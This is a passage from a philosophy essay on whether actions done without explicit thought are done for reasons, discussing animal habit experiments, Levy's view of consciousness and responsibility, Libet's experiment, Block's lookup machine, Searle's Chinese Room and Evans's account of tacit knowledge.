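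Hans-Johann Glock argues in "Can Animals Act for Reasons?" (2009) that the answer depends partly on what reasons are. Like Alvarez, he thinks they are facts about the world. A dog that comes to the door because it hears its owner's key therefore needs to notice only the key and the door. If the dog's reason were its own belief, we might expect it to consider that belief before acting on it. Glock also thinks some animals can deliberate, though he holds that they could act for reasons without this ability.

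John McDowell agrees that an animal running from a predator is responding to danger, and that danger is a reason to run. But he thinks the animal isn't responding to the danger *as* a reason, because it can't step back from its urge to run and ask whether it should. People can do this, and in his view only they act for reasons in the demanding sense. Korsgaard likewise thinks that only people can ask whether the grounds on which they are inclined to act are good.

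This is a real difference between people and dogs, and it explains why we ask people, but not dogs, to justify what they do. But a person who runs from a bull doesn't usually step back to consider whether she should run either. McDowell thinks that her ability to do so makes her running a different kind of response from the dog's, even when she doesn't use it. We can accept that she is answerable for her action in a way the dog isn't and still say that both run because of the danger. Like the taking condition on inference, the requirement that she see the danger as a reason seems to add something to many of her actions without explaining how the danger leads her to run.

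### Spoiling a rat's food

Psychologists use a three-step procedure called outcome devaluation to tell whether an animal is pursuing a goal or just doing what it has been conditioned to do.

1. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, they make the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of it or by injecting a drug that makes it feel sick after eating it.
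3. They put the rat back with the lever and count how often it presses, without giving it any food.

The last step works only if the lever delivers nothing, because a rat that still got the spoiled food could learn directly that pressing now leads to something nasty. When no food comes, the rat can press less only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is no longer worth having. A rat that merely has an urge to press when it sees the lever should at first press as much as before.

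In the classic experiment, published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. The experimenters then made some rats sick after eating the food they had earned, and others sick after eating the free food. When tested, the first group pressed the lever less than the second. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The first group apparently pressed less because they no longer wanted the food that pressing had earned them.

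In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less once it had been spoiled, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing as before, even though they wouldn't eat the food when they got the chance. So a rat can start out pressing for the food and end up pressing from habit, while its everyday behavior looks much the same. Later experiments found that the way presses were rewarded also made a difference.

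The evidence is mixed on whether longer training also makes people less sensitive to the value of what they are working for. In a study reported in 2009 by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, volunteers pressed buttons to earn snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days did not. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce this effect of longer training. Two were attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, and the others used different tasks.

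These failures show that we can't assume an action has become a mere habit just because someone has done it many times. Someone who claims that Pete now takes the umbrella out of habit, and no longer to stay dry, needs more evidence than the number of mornings he has taken it. The failures don't rule out such habits in people, because three days of pressing buttons is very little compared with twenty years of driving, and people in an experiment may be paying unusual attention to what they do.

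### The test as a criterion of intentional action

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed using tests like these to decide whether an animal acts intentionally. They held that an intentional action depends on a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. Devaluation is the test for the desire. To test for the belief, an experimenter changes what the action leads to and sees whether the animal changes its behavior.

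Many sensible-looking actions may fail the second test. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger (1986), chicks had to get to a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as they walked towards it. If they walked away from it, the bowl followed them and caught up. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. This suggests that a chick walking towards food in ordinary conditions is simply drawn to it, even though it looks as if it believes that walking will get it there. Rats, by contrast, can learn to press a lever less if not pressing becomes the way to get food.

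Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected in 1995 that this criterion is too strict, because an animal could fail to adapt to such a strange world and still act intentionally in its usual one. This seems right, since a person wearing glasses that reversed left and right would also reach the wrong way for a while, and that wouldn't show that she never reaches for a cup on purpose. Failing a test is better evidence against intentional action when the animal has had time to learn how things have changed.

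The same applies to devaluation. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that rats made sick by a food sometimes went on pressing a lever for it until they had tasted it again. Apparently they kept pressing because they hadn't yet found out that they disliked the food, not out of habit.

A rat could also pass the test for the wrong reason. The lever might remind it of the food, so that once the food has been spoiled, the rat avoids the lever because it finds it unpleasant. Dickinson and colleagues ruled this out in 1996 by giving rats a pole that earned one food when pushed left and another when pushed right. After one food lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Both directions involved the same pole, so a dislike of the pole can't explain the difference.

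Even the rat with the pole doesn't meet every condition philosophers have proposed. It may have no concept of a reason, and it certainly can't justify pushing left. The experiment also doesn't show whether the rat is consciously thinking about food as it pushes. It does show that the rat's behaviour depends both on what it wants and on what it has learned about how to get it, whereas the merely conditioned Pete's behaviour did not. Davidson would still refuse to call these states a desire and a belief, but he would have to rely on his argument about language, because his causal theory gives him no grounds for refusing.

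People may pass the devaluation test partly because they have time to stop themselves from acting out of habit. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues had volunteers practise pressing keys in response to symbols, then changed the correct keys for some of the symbols. Volunteers pressed the new keys when they could take their time, but those who had practised for several days often pressed the old ones when they had to respond very quickly. The driver is also well practised and has little time. If she brakes for a ball on the test track even though she knows that no child can be behind it, she may still be able to take her foot off the pedal a moment later.

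## What does explicit thought add?

If the driver on the test track takes her foot off the brake, she does so because she remembers that an engineer is rolling the balls. She may have learned this over breakfast, and it isn't part of any braking routine, but it can still interrupt her braking. Neil Levy thinks people can use knowledge this freely only when they are conscious of it. On this basis, he argues in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are conscious of the facts that make it good or bad.

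This claim is about responsibility, so Pete could still take the umbrella for a reason while thinking about a phone call. But if Levy is right, what people do without conscious thought may not show what they value, even when they do it for a reason.

### Levy's argument

Levy cares about what people can do with information, and thinks it doesn't matter how being conscious of it feels. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, disagrees. In Levy's sense, someone is conscious of a fact if it is affecting what she does or thinks and she could recall it without special prompting. He relies on global workspace theory, which says that the brain broadcasts conscious information to many otherwise separate systems, such as those for planning, memory and speech. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, explains the argument roughly as follows.

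1. If someone isn't conscious of a fact, her brain doesn't broadcast it widely.
2. A fact that her brain doesn't broadcast widely can't interact with the full range of her beliefs, values and goals.
3. Her action expresses her evaluative stance, her own view of what matters, only if the facts that make it good or bad have interacted with those attitudes.
4. So her action expresses her evaluative stance only if she is conscious of those facts.

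Levy similarly argues that people control the moral side of what they do only if they are conscious of it. Most theories of responsibility require either control or the expression of the agent's stance, so he concludes that responsibility requires consciousness.

One of Levy's examples is a 2005 experiment in which Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other was well educated. People tended to rate whichever quality the man had as more important for the job. Levy thinks they could check that quality against their values, and found nothing wrong with it, but couldn't check their preference for a man because they weren't conscious of it. He therefore denies that the decision expressed their evaluative stance, though he still calls it sexist.

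Pete seems to meet Levy's definition even in the hard version of his case, because the clouds affect what he does and he could easily recall them. But the argument also requires the clouds to interact with his other attitudes, and a fact can be easy to recall without the brain broadcasting it at the time. Levy thinks that, empirically, facts that are easy to recall are also broadcast. Pete's case may be an exception, because his attention is on the phone call.

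### Kenneth Parks

Early on 24 May 1987, a Canadian named Kenneth Parks got up from his couch, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' home. He choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Then he went to a police station. Parks said he had been sleepwalking. He and several relatives had a history of it, and two sleep studies found that his sleep was abnormal. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict.

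Levy explains the drive by what he calls action scripts. These are chains of practised movements, each triggering the next, as when an experienced driver changes gear. Scripts can produce surprisingly complicated behaviour. Another sleepwalker, who had taken a drug for insomnia, sent three emails in six minutes inviting friends to dinner and drinks. But a script responds only to the cues a person has learned to build into it. On Levy's account, Parks could follow the road, but he wasn't conscious that he was stabbing an innocent woman who was begging him to stop. What he cared about never influenced his response to these facts, so the killing didn't express his evaluative stance.

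This convincingly explains why Parks isn't to blame, but he was still far more flexible than a man having a seizure. He got through several sets of traffic lights and into a house. Levy accepts that some reasons would have changed what Parks did, and denies only that he responded to reasons regularly enough to be responsible. So perhaps Parks turned the wheel for a reason, such as a bend in the road, even though his values didn't influence where he was going.

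Parks's case is also a poor guide to people who are awake. Sleepwalking affects memory and judgement as well as awareness, so we can't tell how much of the difference between Parks and an ordinary driver comes from awareness alone. When Pete thinks about his phone call, the rest of his mind can still affect what he does. If his wife called out that the umbrella was broken, he would probably put it down.

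The science behind the argument is also disputed. Hatcher (2022) reports in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness* that Chandra Sripada denies that flexible control requires bringing together information from across the mind, while Liad Mudrik and colleagues deny that only consciousness makes this possible. Mudrik's evidence, from 2011, was that pictures of odd scenes reached awareness sooner than pictures of normal ones, as if people had already noticed something wrong. But in 2016 Pieter Moors and colleagues reported failing to reproduce this result, which helps Levy's argument.

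Hatcher raises a different objection that doesn't depend on the science. Zac sneaks off with a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow. An unconscious wish to impress his dead father, who admired boldness, moves him to take it. The thought of the widow's poverty doesn't motivate him and, if anything, makes taking the bag harder. Zac seems blameworthy, although he isn't conscious of anything that is moving him. Hatcher concludes that it is enough to be conscious of a consideration that *could* have moved one to act differently. If so, consciousness matters here because it gave Zac a chance to stop, which he could have taken without knowing why he wanted the bag.

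King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, think consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it. We blame people for forgetting birthdays, and when we look for an earlier conscious choice to blame, we often find only something else they forgot, such as putting the date in a calendar. They also point out that what people do spontaneously can reveal more about them than what they do after careful thought. For example, a man who laughs at a cruel joke before he can stop himself may be revealing his real attitudes.

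Other critics think Levy excuses too few people. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent trainee priests across a campus, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with plenty of time, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. Levy holds the hurried ones responsible because they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help. Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, replies that people may be no better able to assess an unnoticed effect of their circumstances than an unconscious bias. He relies partly on priming experiments, a kind of study that has often failed to replicate. But his point about consistency still holds, because it is hard to say why an unnoticed preference for men should excuse someone if an unnoticed effect of being late doesn't.

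### Taking part in one's own action

David Velleman thinks that an action may have the right mental causes even though the agent takes no part in it. In his example, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend makes some careless remarks, the man answers more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that he had been building up grievances for weeks and had already resolved to end the friendship. His resentment caused the resolution, and the resolution caused his words, but he may feel that the words came from his resentment rather than from him.

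Velleman's worry resembles the one behind Korsgaard's demand that people be moved by recognising their reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency, he looks for an attitude that the agent can't disown, and settles on the desire to act in accordance with reasons. On his view, the agent takes part in producing an action when this desire helps to produce it.

Alfred Mele replies that a desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires don't. He also thinks the man in the quarrel did take part, though in a defective way. This seems right, since the man would owe his friend an apology, and it would be a poor one if he blamed his resentment for what he said. The causal theory is supposed to explain intentional action, and an action can be intentional even if the agent wouldn't endorse it.

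Neither side needs the man to rehearse anything. The desire to act in accordance with reasons could be a standing attitude that operates while he thinks about something else. Rehearsal also wouldn't guarantee that he took part properly, since he might have gone over his grievances all the way to the meeting and arrived angrier. Noticing his resolution beforehand might have helped, because he could then have asked himself whether he wanted to lose a friend.

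Michael Bratman agrees with Velleman that the causal theory doesn't explain how people govern themselves, but he looks for the explanation in their plans. Once Mona has decided to go to Paris in June, she books a hotel, turns down a party that weekend, and doesn't reopen the question every morning. People also have what Bratman calls self-governing policies, which are policies about which desires to treat as reasons. Someone who often wants revenge may have a policy of giving that desire no weight. Such policies connect what he does this year with what he does next year, and Bratman thinks this is why they can represent his own standpoint.

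Plans and policies are standing attitudes, and they would be of little use if people had to keep thinking about them. It is harder to see how Mona could have formed her plan without explicit thought. When she turns down the party, nothing in front of her has to do with Paris, so she must be able to represent a weekend that hasn't happened yet. Whether she has to do so consciously depends on how much people can work out unconsciously.

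### Unconscious arithmetic

Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and colleagues (2012) tried to find out by showing people sums they couldn't see. According to *Definitely maybe*, they chose arithmetic because it seems to need consciousness if anything does. They showed a sum, such as 9 − 3 − 4, to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other, which can keep the sum out of awareness for a couple of seconds. A number then appeared in plain view, and people had to say it aloud. They were slightly quicker when it was the answer to the hidden sum (here, 2). This happened with subtraction but apparently not with addition.

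In *Regressive research* (2017), David Shanks criticises the study. Only three of the study's nine experiments included an objective test of whether people could see what was hidden. Researchers commonly use such tests to exclude anyone who scores better than chance, but scores depend partly on luck. Some of the people who remain can therefore see more than their scores suggest, and they may be producing the effect.

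In 2018 Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the original data and found only weak evidence that the hidden sums had any effect, and no good evidence that subtraction differed from addition. Andrew Karpinski and colleagues repeated the experiment and didn't get the original pattern.

There is better evidence that unseen numbers can affect simple judgments. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* (2024) describes experiments by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues in which people judged whether a number was larger than 5. They were faster if an unseen number just before it was on the same side of 5. The paper also reports that people can relate two unseen numbers to each other. But results vary a great deal, even among studies that hide things in the same way. Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues (2023) call the overall picture "strikingly heterogeneous"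 in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*.

So nobody has firmly established that people can do even a short new calculation unconsciously. This doesn't count against Pete, because he isn't working out anything new. He also sees the clouds and could think about them if he wanted to, while the people in these experiments couldn't see the sums.

### If-then plans

Explicit thought can also affect an action long after the thought is over. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studies plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". For example, Pete might tell himself, "If I see dark clouds as I leave, I'll take the umbrella," instead of just intending to stay dry.

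In an early experiment by Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter, students agreed to write a report about Christmas Eve within two days of it. About 70% of those who had decided when and where to write it did so, compared with about a third of the others. Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of such plans, with more than 8,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. Sheeran and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on what the researchers measured.

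People don't seem to need to think about the plan again when the moment to act comes. In 2001 Brandstätter and colleagues asked people to press a button when certain numbers appeared, while doing another task. Planning to respond especially quickly to one number made people respond faster to it, even when the other task was demanding.

The automatic response created by an if-then plan still seems to depend on what the person wants, as the lever-pressing of a briefly trained rat does. Sheeran, Thomas Webb and Gollwitzer found in 2005 that if-then plans helped students to study only when they strongly intended to study. The planner therefore seems to differ from the merely conditioned Pete, who reaches for the umbrella stand whenever the sky is dark.

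Planning also differs from conditioning in that a single thought can replace hundreds of repetitions. It doesn't follow that an earlier thought is what makes an action count as done for a reason, since that would lead back to Arpaly and Schroeder's regress. Pete might have picked up the same sensitivity to clouds from his parents without ever making a plan.

### Libet's experiment

A famous experiment by Benjamin Libet seems to show that conscious thought comes too late to matter. Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a moving dot when they first felt the urge. He also recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain before a movement. It began about 350 milliseconds before the time at which people reported feeling the urge. Many have concluded that the brain decides first and the conscious intention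 does nothing.

Libet's participants had a reason to move at some point, because he had asked them to, but no reason to move at one moment rather than another. They were like someone choosing between identical pairs of stockings. Even if the brain settles such choices before people are aware of it, Mona's thoughts about the Louvre could still affect whether she buys a ticket. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with choices about which charity would receive $1,000. They found the usual readiness potential before the arbitrary choices, but little or no sign of it before the ones that mattered.

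The readiness potential may not reflect a decision. Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012) proposed that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that people with no particular reason to move at a given moment will move when it happens to cross a threshold. If so, researchers who look only at the seconds before each movement will see activity rising, just as someone who looks only at the days before floods will see a river rising. The start of the rise need not mean that the movement was already settled.

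In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues reported a much longer gap. They could predict from brain scans which of two buttons someone would press about seven seconds before the press, but they were right only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, point out that if people's actions were fixed seven seconds ahead, nobody could drive a car. The driver who brakes for a ball has about a second and a half to react. Shepherd and Levy think the scans picked up an inclination, which people can still act against.

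### Which abilities need explicit thought

Standing attitudes are enough for Pete to take his umbrella because of the clouds. They are also enough for people to follow through on a plan, keep to a policy, and respond to a familiar hazard in a way that fits what they want. In each case, the relevant belief or intention can guide the action while the person thinks about something else.

The case for explicit thought is stronger when someone has to combine things she has never combined before. Mona has to compare a weekend in Paris with other ways of spending the money, and someone choosing a police chief has to ask whether she would value a streetwise woman as highly as a streetwise man. The evidence that these tasks *need* explicit thought is mostly that people do them consciously and that nobody has reliably shown people doing anything so complicated unconsciously. Better experiments could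 change that. Explicit thought can occur without words, as people with aphasia show. It can also occur well before the action, as when someone notices her bias and makes a plan that changes whom she hires the next day.

Being conscious of a fact also involves much less than telling yourself that it is a reason. If Parks had been awake, hearing his mother-in-law beg him to stop would probably have been enough to make him put down the knife. He wouldn't have had to tell himself that her pleas were a reason to do so.

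## Does behaving with understanding require anything inside?

If Parks had been awake and put down the knife, his stopping would have shown that he understood his mother-in-law, whether or not he told himself anything. But if two creatures could respond to people in all the same ways and only one of them understood, then understanding people can't just be responding to them in the right ways, and what goes on inside the creature matters too.

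### Knowing how to go on

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who watches another person write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and suddenly says that he can go on. The watcher may have been trying out formulas and hit on n² + n − 1, or he may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He may simply recognise the series, or he may write 41 without thinking anything except that it's easy.

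Wittgenstein denies that any of these experiences is the understanding. The formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. People can feel that something is easy and then get stuck. The man who just writes 41 may understand the series without having thought of a formula. Wittgenstein advises us to stop thinking of understanding as a mental process and to look at the circumstances in which people say "Now I can go on". If the observer has learned algebra, the formula gives him a good reason to say this.

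Understanding also doesn't last in the same way as a thought or a feeling. Wittgenstein asks when someone knows how to play chess, and whether it is all the time or only while making a move. A headache can stop at noon, but a chess player doesn't stop knowing the rules when she starts thinking about lunch. Her knowledge is more like an ability, as is Pete's belief that umbrellas keep off rain.

Wittgenstein's examples don't show that nothing inside matters, because they concern only things the person would notice, such as formulas and feelings. He also considers the idea that knowing something is a state of an apparatus in the mind or brain, which explains what the person does. He objects that there should then be a way to tell whether someone is in that state from how the apparatus is built, as well as from what it does, but teachers have only the pupil's behaviour to go on. The objection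 is fair when we know nothing about the apparatus, but it would be much weaker if someone could say what to look for.

Alison Hills gives a fuller account of one kind of understanding in "Understanding Why" (2016). Suppose Pete understands that his umbrella keeps him dry because water doesn't soak through nylon. On Hills's account, he can do the following in the right circumstances:

- follow someone else's explanation of why the umbrella keeps him dry;
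- explain it in his own words;
- conclude from the facts about nylon that the umbrella will keep him dry;
- draw a similar conclusion about a similar case, such as a nylon jacket;
- give the right explanation when he is told that the umbrella keeps him dry;
- give the right explanation for the jacket too.

Someone who has only memorised the sentence "It's because of the nylon" would have trouble with the jacket. Pete can have all these abilities while he thinks about his phone call.

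The demand for an explanation in words may be too strong for understanding in general. PH, who had severe aphasia, could work out what someone with a false belief would expect, but he might have struggled to explain how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* describes Ryle's example of a villager who walks to the church without reflection and can lead a stranger there, but would have to learn a new skill to draw a map. Hills could reply that she is discussing only understanding *why* something is so, or that PH wasn't in the right circumstances.

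It is also hard to list what someone who understands something will do. Some philosophers think that to understand the word "if" is to be disposed to make certain inferences, such as concluding that the streets are wet from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it rained". Besson (2010), in *Understanding the Logical Constants and Dispositions*, objects that this view conflicts with some good ways of showing that one understands the word. For example, someone who believes both premises may look outside, see dry streets and decide that it didn't rain after all. She still understands "if", but what she infers depends on her other beliefs.

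### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett deals with this problem by attributing beliefs and desires all together. To predict a chess computer's next move, we can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for its best move. This is much easier than studying its program, and calculating what its circuits will do is hopeless in practice. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. He thinks that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way, across many situations, really has beliefs and desires, namely the ones that best predict what it does. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm tells us little that we couldn't predict just as easily from how it works.

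Nothing here requires Pete to have a sentence about umbrellas in his head. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett compares Ryle's view of the mind to the truth about bank balances. An overdrawn customer's balance is a matter of what the bank will do, such as honour his cheques up to a certain amount and charge him interest. It isn't a container of "anti-cash" with his name on it, as he might imagine. People can know everything worth knowing about balances without knowing how the bank keeps track of them.

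However, Dennett thinks Ryle was too confident that discoveries about the brain would reveal little about the mind. He says Ryle might have been right if brains weren't so much more complicated than banks. Dennett distinguishes questions about what people do from questions about how their brains make it possible, and suspects the hardest problems lie between the two. So for Dennett, inner structure matters because it has to produce the pattern of behavior we predict, but its parts needn't correspond one by one to the beliefs we attribute.

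Amelie is a difficult case for this view. Wanting to see Carol and wanting to see Steve may predict her trip equally well. Dennett can look at what she does in Chicago and in other circumstances, but he accepts that sometimes no further fact settles what someone believes or wants. Davidson would say there is such a fact, because one desire caused the trip and the other didn't.

### Block's lookup machine

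A more direct objection is that a machine could behave intelligently without having any intelligence. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He considers the view that a machine has intelligence if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

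He then imagines programmers listing every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's contributions are sensible. They might decide what to include by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next sentence in that conversation. When the person answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The argument is simple:

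1. This machine is able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.
2. It has no intelligence, because it only searches a list and copies from it.
3. So being able to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

In one of Block's examples, Jones seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but he is just copying each one's moves against the other. When we find this out, we stop crediting Jones with the moves. Block thinks we should treat the machine the same way and credit any clever pun it makes to the programmer who thought of it.

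Block allows that intelligent creatures may be unlike us inside. If we met Martians who talked and traded with us and made films we enjoyed, he argues, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because their brains used different methods. His argument rules out one way of producing behaviour, but leaves open how many others are enough for intelligence.

He also thinks programmers could in principle extend the list to everything a robot might see and do. A robot with a complete enough list would pass every test that distinguishes Pete from his merely conditioned double. It would fetch the umbrella from the kitchen, and leave it where it was on days when the robot was staying in, without putting together what it wanted and what it knew.

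### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

The machine's list would have far more entries than the observable universe has atoms, which is around 10⁸⁰. Suppose that conversations are only 100 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word, and that there are 50,000 possible tokens. There are then 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Most are gibberish, which the programmers could leave out, but if even one in 10³⁰⁰ were sensible, the list would still have 10¹⁷⁰ entries. Block's own rough figure for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

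Block mentions some ways to save space. The programmers could store a single reply to each thing the other person might type, instead of every sensible conversation. But if she types half of the 100 tokens, they must still prepare for about 10²³⁵ possibilities, including gibberish. They could also restrict her to the 850 words of Basic English, but that still allows more than 10¹⁴⁶ sequences of 50 words.

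None of this matters for Block's main purpose, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and an imaginary case can refute such a claim. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips count as alive, we could reject the definition without knowing the right one. Block adds that if matter were infinitely divisible, the list might even fit inside a head-sized object.

The size does matter to what good conversation is evidence for. McDermott (2013) reports in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that Turing wasn't defining thought. He needed to claim only that a machine that does well in the test thinks in the actual world, not in every possible world. Since nobody can build Block's machine, it doesn't threaten that claim. If something can reply sensibly to anything we type for an hour, it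 can't be looking up whole conversations. It must store far less than the full list and use the same information in many different replies. So its behaviour is some evidence of how it is organised inside.

This inference is only as reliable as the test. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block suggests that a program with a fairly small set of stored replies and tricks like these might do as well in the test as the bored, inattentive people judges would often meet. Language models, however, memorise only some of their training text, according to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026). Their capacity to memorise is limited, and they also produce text that wasn't in the training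 data. So they aren't literal lookup machines, but this doesn't show what they do instead.

Block reports that Dennett wanted to amend the definition so that a system is intelligent only if it replies sensibly without a search that grows explosively as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside. He also asks whether the system must avoid this growth altogether or can just delay it for long enough. Human brains might fail the stricter condition, and some version of his machine might meet the looser one. This is a good objection to the amended definition, but the practical inference from good conversation to inner organisation doesn't depend on that definition.

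McDermott doubts that the machine is obviously unintelligent. If someone wrote a program that worked like a human mind, software could in principle turn it into a table without anyone having to think up the replies. Programmers often make programs faster by storing answers in advance. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the original program, so we couldn't just assume that it lacked the original's mental states.

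But optimising a program can remove the thing we were interested in. Two children may both say that seven eights are 56, when one has worked it out by adding and the other has memorised it. Similarly, if running the original program counts as thinking, making the table may have taken a great deal of thought, while looking up a reply may take none. McDermott's argument does show that the simplicity of the lookup procedure doesn't settle the question, since the table itself may have a very complicated structure.

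*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The typing machine can't connect its words with anything outside the conversation. It may type that it's raining, but the weather doesn't affect what it types. Still, Block's robot could have a list that covers what it sees, so this difference isn't an adequate defence of the view that behaviour is enough.

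### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the rules tell him which Chinese characters to send back, identifying them only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concludes that a computer can't understand Chinese just by running a program, since he is doing everything the computer would do.

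Searle and Block both describe systems that give good answers without understanding, but Block argues that the right *behaviour* isn't enough, while Searle argues that the right *program* isn't enough. Someone who thinks the right program is enough can therefore agree with Block and say that the lookup machine runs the wrong program. Block himself thinks that some systems in which little people shuffle symbols would be intelligent, if the causal relations among the systems' states mirrored those among ours.

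The systems reply is that Searle is only a part of the system, rather like a computer's processor, and it is the whole system of man, rules and paper that understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that a person understands whatever a system inside him understands. A defender of the systems reply can deny that. If we ask Searle in English what the last question was about, he has no idea, but if we ask in Chinese, we get a sensible answer. Perhaps his body now supports two separate sets of abilities. Searle finds this absurd, and it is strange, but the example alone doesn't show that it is false. The systems reply doesn't show that the larger system understands, either, only that we can't find out by asking the man.

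Searle thinks that understanding depends on something inside, namely causal powers that brains have and programs lack. His Chinese room example also counts against treating inner rehearsal as enough for understanding. The man in the room consciously goes through every rule before he acts, but he still doesn't understand what he is saying in Chinese.

### One hundred states or twenty

In 1981 Gareth Evans proposed a way to tell how a speaker's understanding is organised. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains it using Evans's example of a language with ten names and ten predicates. The name "a" stands for John and the predicate "F" means "is bald", so "Fa" means that John is bald. Combining each name with each predicate gives 100 sentences.

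A speaker might have 100 separate dispositions, one for understanding each sentence, or she might have 20, one for each of ten names and ten predicates, and use two of them whenever she hears a sentence. Once she knows the whole language, she will understand the same 100 sentences either way. Ryle held that having a disposition isn't being in any particular state. To be brittle, for example, is simply to break easily. On his view, there may be nothing to disagree about. But Evans means dispositions in what he calls a full-blooded sense, as underlying states that cause what the speaker does, so he can ask how many of them she has.

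We can find out by watching how she learns and what she forgets. Suppose she has heard all ten sentences about John and all ten sentences that call somebody bald. That is 19 different sentences, because "John is bald" belongs to both groups.

| What happens | If she has 100 separate states | If she has 20 shared states |
|---|---|---|
| She learns those 19 sentences | She has to learn the other 81 separately | She can understand the other 81 without hearing them first |
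| An injury destroys the state for "Fa", or the one for "a" | She loses one sentence | She loses all ten sentences about John |
| She finds out that "F" really means "is tall" | She has to correct ten sentences separately | She corrects all ten at once |

Either speaker can understand "Fa" immediately, without first saying to herself that "a" stands for John. This account gives us something like the description of the apparatus that Wittgenstein said was missing, one that goes beyond listing what it does. The evidence is still partly behavioural, but it includes how abilities arise and break down together.

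Martin Davies suggested using evidence from corrections partly because evidence from injuries can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes his example of a speaker whose brain stores the meanings of 100 sentences separately in a grid, where each row and each column depends on its own nutrient. If a nutrient runs out, she loses the meanings of ten sentences that share a name or a predicate, as if she had lost a single shared state. But correcting one of those meanings wouldn't correct the other nine. According to the same paper, evidence from corrections may not be foolproof either, since some equally irrelevant mechanism might produce the pattern expected from a shared state.

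Wright has a different objection. Suppose we discover that one brain state is involved whenever the speaker understands a sentence about John. We could record this by listing the 100 sentence meanings and adding a note about the brain, so why say instead that she tacitly knows what "a" stands for? This is a serious question for anyone who wants a theory of meaning to describe what speakers know. It matters less here, because on either description a single state contributes to ten different abilities.

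### Organisation without rehearsal

Understanding may therefore require inner organisation but not explicit thought. Block's machine lacks this organisation because it stores every conversation separately. Evans's speaker, who has 20 states shared across sentences, has it even if she has no explicit thoughts as she listens.

Organisation of this kind doesn't amount to having reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* points out that complicated equations describe how a cyclist gets round a corner, although she needn't know them. Evans's test shows that a speaker can be more closely related to the meanings of her words, because she has a real state corresponding to each one. But he denied that such a state is an ordinary belief. Wright explains the difference with a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. A person who believes that the food is poisonous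 may avoid it too, but she can use her belief in any number of other projects. She may keep the food away from her family, take tiny doses to build up resistance, or eat just enough to get out of an obligation. Tacit knowledge of grammar is more like the rat's state, which has only one use, because it serves only to produce and understand speech. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such tacit knowledge isn't any form of knowledge.

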